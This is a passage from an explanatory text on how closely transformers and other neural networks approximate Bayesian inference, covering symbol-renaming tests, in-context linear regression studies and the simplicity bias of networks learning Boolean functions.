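One pair doesn't favor a rotation over an arbitrary map, because some rotation fits any single pair. A second pair that fits the same rotation multiplies the odds of a rotation by 15, because an arbitrary map would fit it by chance one time in 15. After three pairs, the ideal observer's entropy for the next output is 0.056 bits, compared with 3.70 bits if it knew only that the map was one-to-one.

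Here the answer for a new input is very probable but not determined, since some arbitrary maps also fit the pairs. The posterior probability of a rotation also depends on the prior. If only 1% of the maps were rotations, it would be 13% after two pairs and 68% after three. But a pair that breaks the pattern reduces it to zero under any prior.

A transformer with 2.8 million parameters learned this task fairly well, with an average entropy error of 0.12 bits. Dalal and colleagues also calculated the posterior probability of a rotation from the network's output probabilities, and it was off by 0.04 on average. When a pair broke the pattern, the network's uncertainty jumped at once, as it should. The hypothetical learner, by contrast, kept answering 3 after the labels had ruled out the constant rule.

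The network learned the two parts of the task at different times. In one run, it only ruled out used outputs for about 80,000 steps, then suddenly began to recognise rotations. Starting with 95% rotations and gradually reducing the share to half made learning about five times as fast.

### Renaming the symbols

An ideal observer's inference doesn't depend on the names of the symbols. For example, the pairs 3 → 5 and 7 → 9 suggest a rotation by two. Renaming the four numbers *dog*, *cup*, *sun* and *tree* turns these pairs into *dog* → *cup* and *sun* → *tree*. Every map has a renamed version with the same prior probability, and the renamed version fits the renamed pairs exactly when the original map fits the original pairs. Each renamed map therefore has the same posterior probability as its original.

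Dalal and colleagues renamed the symbols at random for every sequence and began each sequence with a key that gave the order of the new names. The ideal observer needs that order to tell which maps are rotations, and with the key its score would have been the same as before.

The transformer's error rose from 0.12 to 1.28 bits, about what a network would score if it correctly ruled out used outputs but did not account for rotations. The key did not help the transformer, and in tests on a larger model, removing the key or replacing it with a wrong one made no difference.

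More parameters and more training hardly helped. A network with 316 million parameters still had an error of 1.17 bits. Training a 25-million-parameter network for 500,000 steps instead of 150,000 left its error at 1.28 bits. With integers, by contrast, a network with 152 million parameters reduced the error to 0.005 bits.

Dalal and colleagues then gave the symbols arbitrary labels that stayed the same in every sequence. The error fell to 0.009 bits, so the network needs only labels with a stable meaning, not integers. The small network with integers had a much larger error, 0.12 bits, but differences between training runs are a more likely cause than the labels. Integers are also just fixed arbitrary labels to a network trained from scratch, because it starts with no information about their order. Even when both used integers, one 25-million-parameter network reached 0.008 bits, while another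 was still at 0.097 after 436,000 steps.

The difficulty lies in combining translation with addition. A network trained only to translate labels into numbers using the key scored 100% within 1,500 steps. A separate network trained to translate a label, add a number and give the label of the result scored 18.6% after 150,000 steps, where chance is 6.25%.

Other small transformers have learned similar combinations. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained one on problems such as *b = 17, b + 19 = ?*, modulo 59. The values of the letters changed from problem to problem, but the numbers always meant the same. The network scored over 98%, including on sums it had never seen. It learned to add plain numbers before it learned to look up letters. It also needed at least one problem with two letters, the hardest kind, for every five with none. The rotation task with changing labels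 had no plain sums to start from. Dalal and colleagues suggest that practice at translating labels during the main training might help, but they haven't tried it.

In *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), the meaning of every symbol changed from sequence to sequence, yet transformers reached near-perfect accuracy on operations that include addition modulo a small number. They seem to have done this without using numbers. If a sequence contained *kc = f*, for example, the network could copy *f* as the answer to *ck*, because the order of the two symbols often doesn't matter. It could also recognise a symbol that acts as zero, and rule out answers that other facts had already used. These comparisons were possible because the sequences contained up to 200 facts. A rotation sequence has at most 15 pairs, and only the key gives the order of the symbols.

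A transformer can do arithmetic even when the labels change. The failure on rotations shows that this kind of training did not produce the combination of skills they require, even in much larger networks.

The ideal observer also does badly if it isn't told that the labels have changed. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained transformers on random sequences in which each of 64 labels stood for a fixed pair of values, then shuffled the labels without giving a key. After 1,024 symbols, a Bayesian predictor that still assumed the old meanings lost 2.299 bits more per symbol than a predictor that knew the exact probabilities behind the sequence, and the transformer lost 2.309 bits more. This kind of test can't reveal a fault in the transformer's inference, because both predictors make the same false assumption.

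### Rules that survive any renaming

Some patterns don't depend on the order of the symbols. One is the involution, a map that undoes itself, so that if 3 goes to 9, then 9 goes to 3. An involution remains one however the symbols are renamed, so the network doesn't need to know their order. Dalal and colleagues used involutions that never map a symbol to itself. Each divides the 16 symbols into eight pairs, which can be done in 15 × 13 × 11 × … × 1 = 2,027,025 ways.

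Most of the evidence comes from returning inputs, which have already appeared as outputs. Suppose the first two pairs have new inputs and fit an involution. They favour an involution over an arbitrary map by only 1.23 to 1. Now suppose the third input is the output of the first pair, and its output is the first input. An involution always gives this result, while an arbitrary map gives it with probability 1/14. The odds rise to 17 to 1, and the posterior probability of an involution rises to 0.95.

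The small transformer learned this task with both kinds of labels. Its error was 0.011 bits with integers and 0.009 bits with labels that changed in every sequence. It improved steadily from the start.

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, offer a way to describe the difference. They define the renamings that leave a task unchanged as those that preserve the relations the task depends on. All 16! renamings (about 21 trillion) do this for involutions, but only 128 do for rotations. The network can therefore use one method for involutions whatever the labels are, but must adjust its method for rotations to almost every new set of labels.

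Attention is also well suited to involutions. The network needs to find where the current input appeared earlier as an output, then copy the symbol before it. Transformers readily learn this kind of matching and copying. Dalal and colleagues proposed this explanation but did not look inside the network to confirm it.

They also compared involutions with maps made of three-symbol cycles, in which 3 might go to 9, 9 to 4, and 4 back to 3. Under any prior that allows both, a single returning input settles which kind of map it is. If the map is an involution, the answer for every later returning input is then determined. If it is made of cycles and the sequence has shown 3 → 9 and 9 → 4, then 4 must go to 3. With 12 symbols, the network's posterior for the kind of map was off by only about 0.001 under either labelling. Its entropy error was about 0.077 bits, larger than in the first involution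 test.

Integer labels didn't make all arithmetic learnable. The network recognised multiplication by a constant modulo 17, with an error of 0.03 bits. But it failed on rules of the form ax + b modulo 17, the same form as the 25 rules modulo 5, with an error of 1.11 bits. A network nine times as large did no better. Recognising these rules takes a division as well as a subtraction, and Dalal and colleagues argue that training fails to find this longer calculation. They did not try longer training or the gradual start that had helped with rotations, so the training method may be the cause. Either way, these networks have an inductive bias that the ideal observer lacks. They learn patterns that attention can match directly far more easily than patterns that require a calculation, even when the evidence for both is equally strong.

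### Large language models on the involution task

Dalal and colleagues also gave the involution task to five language models, written as text such as "f(3) = 9". The prompt stated that f was one-to-one on the numbers 0 to 15, and the final question was always about a returning input.

| Model | Error in the posterior of an involution | Entropy error in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, integer labels | 0.004 | 0.011 |
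| GPT-4o | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 1.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The language models became more certain as the pairs accumulated, and their posteriors moved in the right direction. But their errors were much larger than the small transformer's, about 55 times as large for GPT-4o. Entropy can also be misleading, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest entropy error of the five but the highest error in its posterior.

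The measurements were rough. OpenAI's models report probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, so Dalal and colleagues spread the remaining probability evenly over the other possible answers. For Claude and Gemini, they asked each question 20 times and counted the answers. So few samples make a model look more certain than it is. If a model gave equal probabilities to 14 numbers, an entropy estimate from 20 samples would be about half a bit too low on average, which is close to Claude's whole error.

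A more basic problem is that the comparison assumes a prior the language models didn't have. The small transformer had learned from millions of sequences that half of the maps were involutions, but the language models' prompt specified only that the map was one-to-one. An observer that considered involutions very rare would be right to stay uncertain longer, so part of the gap may come from a different prior.

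Three of the models were 6% to 9% accurate when prompted to reason step by step. Without any reasoning, GPT-4o's most likely next token was correct 21.4% of the time. Its written reasoning correctly stated that each output could appear only once, but didn't identify the involution and ended in a guess among the unused numbers. This result comes from one prompt and small samples, and newer models may well do better.

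### Is the inference Bayesian inside?

The small transformers may produce their near-Bayesian predictions by a much simpler method than Bayes' rule. For the maps on 20 symbols, a network would match the ideal answer exactly if it copied the earlier output whenever an input had appeared before, and otherwise gave equal probabilities to all the unused symbols. It would not need to represent the 2.4 × 10¹⁸ maps or multiply a prior by a likelihood. Agarwal and colleagues accordingly say their claim is about the function the network computes. Feder and Urbanke, whose transformers also came very close to the Bayesian optimum, warn that "Agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation."

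Evidence from inside the networks is suggestive at best. Agarwal and colleagues found that removing any one layer of the transformer raised its error more than tenfold. In its deeper layers, attention concentrated on the symbols that were still possible, and the internal numbers lay along a curve ordered by how uncertain the ideal observer would be. They interpret these results as the network eliminating hypotheses layer by layer. But a network following the short recipe would also have to track which symbols are unused and how many there are, so it could show the same signs.

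Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, made a more direct comparison. For tasks such as predicting a biased coin, the ideal observer needs to store only a few numbers, such as the counts of heads and tails. They trained one network to translate these numbers into the internal state of an LSTM-based network, and another to do the reverse. The translated states generally led to the same predictions as the real ones. However, they were often about as close to the real states for an untrained network as for a trained one. A network with a running memory retains information about its inputs even before training, so finding the counts inside it doesn't prove that it has learned to use them.

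Even the beliefs that a network's predictions imply can be hard to identify. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, give an example in which two quite different posteriors lead to the same average prediction. To tell such cases apart, they let the network continue a sequence for a long time and work out which task the completed sequence implies. Repeating this many times gives a sample from the network's implied posterior, and starting from an empty sequence gives its implied prior. For a network trained on biased coins, both closely matched the correct distributions. In the rotation task, the network would complete the whole map after two pairs, and about 94% of the completed maps should be rotations. But this method doesn't show the steps that produce the network's outputs either.

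Exoo and colleagues provide stronger evidence about the steps a network takes. They identified the part of their network that performs addition and ran it alone on every pair of numbers, and it was correct 99.94% of the time. They also found that its input was nearly the same whether a problem gave the numbers directly or through letters, so the network appears to use one adding mechanism for both. Nobody has isolated a comparable mechanism for updating a posterior in the networks trained on maps.

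The renaming test gives some indirect evidence about what the networks learned. If a network had learned a general procedure for weighing any list of hypotheses, new labels with a key would only have changed the list. The failure on rotations suggests that training produced separate methods for particular patterns, each of which gives Bayesian answers on the sequences it was trained for. The difference matters only when a network is given rules that were not in its training.

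## Transformers trained on a limited set of linear rules

A transformer that matched its training prior exactly could never learn a rule missing from its training, because it would give that rule a prior probability of zero. In experiments with linear rules, transformers often do learn such rules, so departing from the ideal observer can improve generalisation.

### When the examples fix a linear rule

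A linear rule multiplies each number in the input by a weight and adds the results. With two weights, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose the true weights are (2, 1) and a learner sees that the input (1, 1) gives 3. Any two weights that add up to 3 fit this example, so the candidates form a line through (3, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 3). For the input (1, 0), these three rules give 3, 2 and 0, so the learner's prediction depends on its prior. For the input (2, 2), every rule on the line gives 6.

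A second example, in which (1, −1) gives 1, means that w₁ − w₂ = 1. Only the weights (2, 1) satisfy both equations, so any observer whose prior allows that rule now answers 2 for the input (1, 0). In general, d examples determine a rule with d weights if none of the inputs is a linear combination of the others.

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer on noiseless linear rules with 20 weights. They drew the weights and inputs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and used a new rule for every sequence, 32 million in all. The loss was squared error, which is lowest when the network outputs the mean of the Bayesian predictive distribution. (Cross-entropy is lowest when it outputs the whole distribution.) Under this prior, the ideal prediction comes from least squares, which chooses the weights with the smallest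 total squared error on the examples. If several sets of weights fit perfectly, it takes the set closest to zero. After the first example above, those weights are (1.5, 1.5).

On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of about 1, least squares has an error of 0 after 20 examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, which means its typical miss fell from about 14% of the size of a typical output to about 2%.

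The transformer also did well when the examples determined an answer but not the whole rule. After 10 examples, even the ideal observer has an average error of 0.5 on new inputs. When the test input repeated one of those 10 examples, the transformer's error was 0.001.

### Weights and inputs outside the training range

Garg and colleagues then tested the transformer on problems scaled differently from those in training. After 40 examples, its error was 0.0278 with weights three times as large as in training, and 0.58 with inputs three times as large. Least squares would still not have made any errors. Neither would a Bayesian with the training prior, because a normal distribution makes very large weights improbable but not impossible. The transformer therefore departed from the Bayesian ideal even though the examples determined the answers.

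The case is different if training excludes large weights altogether. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, trained transformers on noiseless polynomials with inputs and coefficients between −1 and 1, then tested them on wider ranges of coefficients. The table gives the transformer's mean squared error on straight lines, y = a + bx, next to the error from always answering zero.

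| Range of a and b | Transformer | Always answering zero |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.000009 | 0.44 |
| −2 to 2 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.62 | 4.0 |
| −5 to 5 | 4.29 | 11.1 |
| −10 to 10 | 27.06 | 44.4 |

Two exact points determine a straight line, so least squares predicts perfectly in every row. If a or b lies outside the training range, the examples eliminate every rule that the training prior allows, so a Bayesian predictor using that prior has no defined answer. The transformer still gives an answer, but its accuracy falls as the lines get steeper or higher.

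Naim and colleagues trace part of the failure to the architecture. Standard transformers rescale their internal numbers just before the output stage, which limits how large a prediction can be. But a transformer trained without that final rescaling also failed on larger coefficients. As a second cause, they suggest that attention concentrates on a few of the examples and gives little or no weight to the rest. They also tried dividing the labels in each prompt by a common factor and then multiplying the prediction by the same factor, but this did not remove the problem. This is puzzling, because shrinking the labels of a steep line gives exactly the labels of a shallower one.

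### Training on a finite list of rules

A prior can also exclude rules within the training range. In another experiment, Garg and colleagues reused the same 10,000 weight vectors throughout training. Predicting with whichever of those vectors was closest to a new rule would give an error of around 0.5, yet the transformer's error on new rules was close to that of the transformer trained on 32 million vectors.

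*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studied this effect by varying the length of the list. Each rule had eight weights, and each sequence contained up to 16 examples. The labels had noise with a variance of 0.25, so the task was not strictly deterministic, but the typical error was only 0.5 on outputs with a typical size of 2.8.

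They compared the transformer with two ideal predictors:

- The list predictor gives equal priors to the rules on the training list and zero to all others. It averages the listed weights, giving each rule a share proportional to exp(−S/2σ²), where S is the rule's total squared error on the examples and σ² is the variance of the noise.
- The general predictor has a prior over all linear rules, the same normal distribution that produced the list. It uses ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise S plus σ² times the sum of the squared weights. Without noise, this becomes least squares.

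The list predictor gives the lowest possible training loss, since every training sequence uses a listed rule, but it can't learn an unlisted one. Suppose the list contains only (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the true rule is again (2, 1). Both listed rules fit the first example, in which (1, 1) gives 3. On the second, in which (1, −1) gives 1, the rule (3, 0) is off by 2 and (0, 3) is off by 4. With a noise variance of 0.25, these errors favour (3, 0) by a factor of e²⁴, or about 26 billion. The list predictor therefore predicts 3 for the input (1, 0), where the true rule gives 2.

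More examples will only raise the probability that the list predictor assigns to (3, 0), the listed rule closest to the truth. The second example would have eliminated both rules if there were no noise, but label noise can always account for the mismatch, so the predictor's answer remains defined but wrong.

From the same two examples, the general predictor estimates the weights as (1.78, 0.89). These estimates are slightly too small because its prior favours weights near zero. If it were given each example ten times, the estimate would be (1.98, 0.99).

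When trained on up to about 64 rules, the transformer closely matched the list predictor. It did well on those rules and badly on new ones. As the number of training rules grew, the transformer's predictions approached those of the general predictor much faster than the list predictor's predictions did.

To locate the change, Raventós and colleagues trained the transformer on more sequences without adding rules. For lists of up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) rules, this brought it closer to the list predictor, as one would expect, since that is the way to reduce the training loss. From 2¹⁵ (32,768) rules upwards, the extra training brought it closer to the general predictor instead. At these sizes, the transformer solved new rules about as well as possible, while the list predictor was still much worse on them.

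Raventós and colleagues tested a third predictor that replaced each listed rule with a cloud of similar rules, and they chose the cloud size that worked best on new rules. The transformer still did better, so an approximate memory of the list doesn't explain its performance.

The threshold also rose slowly with the number of weights, from roughly 2¹⁴ rules for 8 weights to 2¹⁶ for 32. The number of rules needed to cover the space densely grows exponentially with the number of weights, so the transformer can't have relied on having seen a similar rule.

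### Why the transformer changes predictors

The two predictors differ most when there are few examples. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* that on a listed rule both approach the correct weights as examples accumulate. Without noise, a single example would almost always identify a listed rule, because two random rules are very unlikely to give the same output, whereas the general predictor would need eight examples. Memorising the list therefore reduces the training loss mainly on predictions made when the examples alone do not yet determine the rule.

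With lists of intermediate length, Carroll and colleagues found that transformers first approached the general predictor and later moved to the list predictor, so longer training made them worse on new rules. The researchers explain this as a changing trade-off between accuracy and complexity. The general predictor is simpler because it doesn't have to store the list, but the list predictor is more accurate on the training data.

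Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned this idea into a formula. They treat the two predictors as hypotheses and training as the evidence that decides between them:

log odds of the list predictor = γN¹⁻ᵅ × (loss gap) − (complexity gap)

Here N is the amount of training, and α and γ are constants fitted to the results. The loss gap is how much better the list predictor does on the training data. The complexity gap depends on how much longer the list predictor is as a compressed computer program, and a third fitted constant sets how heavily length counts. The transformer's predicted output is an average of the two predictors' outputs, weighted by these odds.

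Early in training N is small, so the complexity gap favours the general predictor. The first term then grows until the list predictor takes over, which happens when

N = [(complexity gap) / (γ × loss gap)]^(1/(1−α)).

A longer list increases the complexity gap. It also reduces the loss gap, since the two predictors become more alike. If α were 0.5, doubling the complexity gap and halving the loss gap would make the change come 16 times as late. With a long enough list, the change may not come within any practical amount of training.

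Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on linear rules, on a classification task and on sequences of balls drawn from urns. On linear rules, it accounted for an average of 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions. That is impressive for a formula with three constants. But its measure of complexity is rough, and in three of the classification conditions they had to multiply the general predictor's program size by five to get a good fit. With a constant learning rate, the transformers also tended to stop short of matching the list predictor, which the formula doesn't predict.

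### Does the general predictor last?

Raventós and colleagues concluded that above the threshold a transformer only gets closer to the general predictor, however long it trains. They trained a small transformer for two million steps and found no reversal. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this conclusion. With lists of 256 or 512 rules, their transformers approached both predictors over 100,000 steps, but approached the list predictor faster. They extrapolate that with more training the transformers would probably have moved away from the general predictor. Under their own formula, however, this change can be postponed indefinitely when the two predictors give nearly the same answers.

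Analysis of the network's internals suggests that the outcome depends on how much it can store. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence followed one of a fixed set of tables, which gave the probabilities for the next symbol based only on the current one. They found two separate circuits. The general circuit looks up earlier occurrences of the current symbol and counts what came next. The memorising circuit identifies the table from the sequence and retrieves that table's stored probabilities.

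The number of tables did not affect how long the general circuit took to form. With few tables, the memorising circuit formed first and the general one never appeared. Above a first threshold, the general circuit formed first, but the memorising one later replaced it. Gibson and colleagues also found evidence of a second threshold, above which the network can't reliably store the tables and so keeps the general method indefinitely. If linear rules behave the same way, both sides of the dispute could be right about lists of different lengths.

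Other results suggest that capacity matters. Raventós and colleagues found that making a small transformer deeper or wider raised the number of rules at which it switched to the general predictor, and Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorised more. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reports the same basic contrast in a simplified mathematical model, where the error on new rules rises as training continues if there are few rules and falls steadily if there are many.

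### Leaving out a whole region of rules

When training rules are chosen at random, the rules left out are scattered among them. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, instead left a whole region of rules out of training. Each rule had ten weights whose squares added up to one, so it was a point on a sphere. They trained transformers on rules within a certain angle of one pole and tested them on the rest, with 50 examples per sequence and, in the main experiment, no noise.

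When the training region extended less than about 120° from the pole, the transformers worked well only on rules inside it. When it extended farther, they worked about equally well on all rules, including those near the opposite pole. A Bayesian with the training prior can do no better on rules outside the region than choose the closest rule inside it. If the region extends 120° and the true rule is at 175°, the closest rule is 55° away and gives a squared error of about 0.85, little better than the error of 1 from always answering zero.

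In ten dimensions, a region of 120° contains about 94% of the sphere, so these transformers had to generalize to only the remaining 6% of rules. But the change also came near 120° in three dimensions, where the same angle covers 75% of the sphere. With a noise variance of 0.25, it came at about 135°. The number of training rules also mattered. Transformers trained on few rules from a large region failed on new rules even inside that region.

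When examples were scarce, transformers trained on rules from a narrow region did better than least squares on rules from that region, because their inductive bias supplied information that the examples did not.

### A mismatch with the training prior or a match with a broader one?

Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above their threshold non-Bayesian because the transformer doesn't match the prior that generated its training data, even though matching it would lower the loss. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the general predictor is also Bayesian, but with a broader prior. They regard in-context learning as approximately Bayesian, assuming that the network favours simple methods and learns from its data less efficiently than an ideal observer.

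The disagreement is partly about whether the true prior is the list of training rules or the distribution that produced the list. An observer that hadn't seen the list would reasonably start with the broader distribution. But Raventós and colleagues trained their main transformer on 128 million sequences. With 32,768 rules, each rule appeared about 3,900 times, and an observer with unlimited memory would have noticed the repetition long before training ended. The broader prior therefore explains the transformer's answers only if something also kept the transformer from learning the list, such as limited storage or a preference for simplicity.

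Good evidence suggests that the broader prior comes from the data. When Raventós and colleagues drew the listed weights from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal one, transformers above the threshold matched the ideal predictor for that distribution. The transformers had learned how the listed rules were distributed, not a fixed preference for ridge regression. Aswadi and colleagues found the same change from the list predictor to the general predictor in the priors and posteriors they recovered from transformers, so the result doesn't depend on comparing average predictions.

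Other studies reach different conclusions about how far the Bayesian description extends. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports that, given enough training, a transformer trained on a mixture of linear and nonlinear rules followed the ideal Bayesian predictions almost exactly. In *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour in Compositional Tasks* (2025), Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues tested small transformers on prompts unlike their training data. Some generalised correctly even where the Bayesian posterior was undefined, by combining parts they had learned separately. Ujváry and colleagues conclude that no form of Bayesian inference based only on the training data can explain this. The two results are compatible because training pushes a network towards the Bayesian answer only on the kinds of sequence found in the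 training data.

The noiseless experiments are the most informative because each rules out a class of priors. Goddard and colleagues' transformers solved rules that the training prior excluded, so that prior can't describe their behavior. Naim and colleagues' transformers failed on straight lines that the examples fixed exactly, so no prior that includes those lines can describe those transformers, unless the observer also allows for errors in the labels. A prior that covers every direction but excludes large weights would be consistent with both results. It would also fit Goddard and colleagues' finding that their transformers could handle rules with smaller weights than any in training. But it leaves the answers for larger weights undefined, so it can't explain the particular errors that transformers make there.

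## Networks learning Boolean functions from part of the table

In the experiments with linear rules, the transformers learned their prior from thousands of training rules. A network trained on a single function cannot learn a prior this way. If its training data don't determine the output for some inputs, its predictions on those inputs show the biases of its architecture and training procedure.

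A Boolean function takes a fixed number of bits, each 0 or 1, and returns one bit. The wiring of the lamp with three switches was a Boolean function of three bits. With seven bits, the table of inputs and outputs has 2⁷ = 128 rows, and there are 2¹²⁸ functions (about 3 × 10³⁸), one for each way of filling in the output column. If a network trains on 64 rows, 2⁶⁴ functions (about 2 × 10¹⁹) fit all of them. As with the lamp, on each row outside the training set, half of these functions return 0 and half return 1.

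Among the functions that fit the training rows, only the prior makes one more probable than another. A wrong prediction on an unseen row therefore means that the learner's prior was a poor match for the target, the function that produced the labels. GPT-4's *Annabeth* was a different kind of error, because the coded letters ruled that answer out.

### Measuring the network prior

Random weights compute some functions far more often than others, so the network prior varies enormously between functions. One example is the perceptron, the simplest neural network, which multiplies each input bit by a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. With seven inputs, it outputs 0 on all 128 rows whenever all seven weights are negative. If each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, this happens one time in 2⁷, or 128. If all functions were equally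 likely, this one would come up one time in 2¹²⁸. It is so common with random weights because negative weights of any size produce it.

If each weight of a perceptron can take only a few values, a computer can try every setting. In *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, Dingle, Pérez and Louis (2020) allowed eight values for each of the seven weights and the bias term, and counted the functions that all 2²⁴ (16.8 million) settings produce.

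Larger networks have too many possible weight settings to check them all, so researchers sample them. In the 2025 study described earlier, Mingard and colleagues used a network with ten layers of 40 units. Each unit sums its weighted inputs and applies the tanh function, which maps the sum to a value between −1 and 1. They drew the weights from a normal distribution with mean 0, ran all 128 inputs through the network and recorded a 1 wherever the final output was positive.

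With a standard deviation of 1, the hundred million draws closely fit a formula that gives each function a probability of 1/(88.7 × its rank). The most probable function comes up about 1.1% of the time and the thousandth about once in 89,000 draws. By this formula, the million most probable functions together have about 16% of the prior probability, although they make up one in 3 × 10³² of all functions.

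To measure complexity, they wrote each function's outputs as a string of 128 bits, with the inputs in numerical order. They then applied a Lempel–Ziv measure, which comes from data compression and counts the distinct patterns needed to build up a string. Repetitive strings have low complexity. Other measures, such as the length of the shortest logical formula, gave a similar picture. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis had already found in 2018 that the network prior obeys a limit of roughly this form:

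P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is the complexity of the function f, and a and b are constants that don't depend on f. The networks consisted of ReLU units, which output their total input if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

The formula gives only an upper limit on a function's probability, so complex functions can't be probable, but some simple ones are improbable too. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the 2025 study, gives an example with two easily stated rules on a table with five input bits. In the first, the output equals the second-to-last bit, which gives the output string 0011 repeated eight times. In the second, the output is 1 when the last two bits are equal, which gives 1001 repeated eight times. After training on 16 of the 32 rows, the network generalised well on the first rule but less well on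 the second, which had never appeared in a hundred million random draws. The network's bias toward simple functions is therefore not quite a bias toward functions with short descriptions.

### Weakening the bias

A network biased towards simplicity might generalise well for some other reason. Mingard and colleagues tested this by varying the strength of the bias in tanh networks, where larger initial weights weaken it. With large weights, a small difference between two inputs can grow from layer to layer until the outputs are barely related. In the limit of infinite width, depth and weight size, the outputs for different inputs become independent coin flips, so every function has the same prior probability.

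This test doesn't work on ReLU networks. Doubling all the weights multiplies the output by a positive number, which doesn't change its sign, so the spread of the weights has almost no effect on the prior.

Mingard and colleagues trained tanh networks whose initial weights had a standard deviation of either 1 or 8. The larger value gives a weaker bias toward simple functions. Each network trained on 64 of the table's 128 rows until it fitted them all, and was then tested on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random initializations for each target function. On simple targets, the networks with the weaker bias made far more errors. On very complex targets, both kinds did badly. The networks with the stronger bias most often learned a function simpler than the target, while those with the weaker bias typically learned one more complex than the target.

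A learner with no preference among the functions that fit the training rows gets half of the unseen rows wrong, and no learner can do better on average over all 2¹²⁸ targets. A network that does better than chance on simple targets must therefore do worse than chance on others. But complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones, so a very slight disadvantage on them can balance a large advantage on the simple ones.

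The spread of the initial weights had the same kind of effect in image classification. Larger initial weights and more layers both led to more errors on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. When Mingard and colleagues made the target more complex by randomising a quarter or half of the digit labels, the networks with the stronger bias lost much of their advantage.

These experiments don't isolate the prior completely, because the size of the initial weights also affects the path of gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues therefore tried to predict the outcome of training from the prior alone.

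A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of the table fits m random training rows with probability about (1 − ε)ᵐ. For example, a function that is wrong on 10% of the rows has about a 1 in 850 chance of fitting 64 training rows. For each level of complexity, this probability was averaged over the five functions closest to the target, then multiplied by the probability that an untrained network computes a function of that complexity.

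The predictions closely matched the complexity of the functions that training found, for both spreads of the initial weights and for several targets and training set sizes. They changed little whether the calculation used the single closest function or the closest fifty. This is good evidence that the prior matters, because the calculation does not include gradient descent. However, it predicts only the learned function's complexity, and many different functions have the same complexity.

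### Why the bias has to be so strong

With a standard deviation of 8, the network is still strongly biased toward simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest ones are about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This bias is not enough to offset the greater number of complex functions. There are roughly 2ᴷ functions of complexity K, so each extra bit of complexity doubles their number. Unless each extra bit also halves the probability of each function, the complex functions together become more probable than the simple ones.

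The next table compares two priors, one proportional to 2⁻ᴷ and the other to 2^(−0.9K), where K is the function's complexity. Each probability is relative to the probability at K = 20 under the same prior.

| Complexity K | Number of functions | One function, 2⁻ᴷ | All together, 2⁻ᴷ | One function, 2^(−0.9K) | All together, 2^(−0.9K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10⁶ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 70 | 10²¹ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 32 |
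| 120 | 10³⁶ | 10⁻³⁰ | 1 | 8 × 10⁻²⁸ | 1,024 |

Under the second prior, a function of complexity 20 is more than 10²⁷ times as probable as one of complexity 120. But there are so many more functions of complexity 120 that an untrained network would compute one of them about a thousand times as often as one of complexity 20. Under the first prior, every level of complexity is equally likely. Mingard and colleagues found a nearly flat distribution like this when the networks' random weights had a standard deviation of 1. When it was 8, nearly all the networks computed complex functions.

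Training data then eliminate most of the complex functions. A function whose outputs look like coin flips fits 64 labels with a probability of 1 in 2⁶⁴, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. If nearly all of the prior is on such functions, the ones that fit have a combined prior of about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, and the target needs a higher prior than that to be more likely than all of them together. With a standard deviation of 8, the very simplest functions have a high enough prior, about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, but a target a million times less probable does not. By this rough calculation, the weaker bias is strong enough only for the very simplest targets.

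A limit on complexity can partly replace a bias towards simple functions. Mingard and colleagues also trained on 100 rows and discarded every learned function above a chosen complexity. The error was lowest when the limit equalled the complexity of the target. As they raised the limit further, the error of a learner with no other bias rose steadily towards chance. The error of the network with the stronger bias hardly changed, because that network rarely learned a complex function. A soft bias can therefore give much of the benefit of a hard limit, even when the target's complexity is unknown.

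### Does gradient descent follow the prior?

A stricter test is whether training finds each function as often as random drawing would. If weights are drawn at random until one set fits every training label, the function they compute is an exact sample from the Bayesian posterior. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared this posterior with the functions found by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples.

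In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even from odd handwritten digits, using 10,000 training images. They repeated the training from up to a million random starts. Two networks counted as computing the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 test images, so there were 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions.

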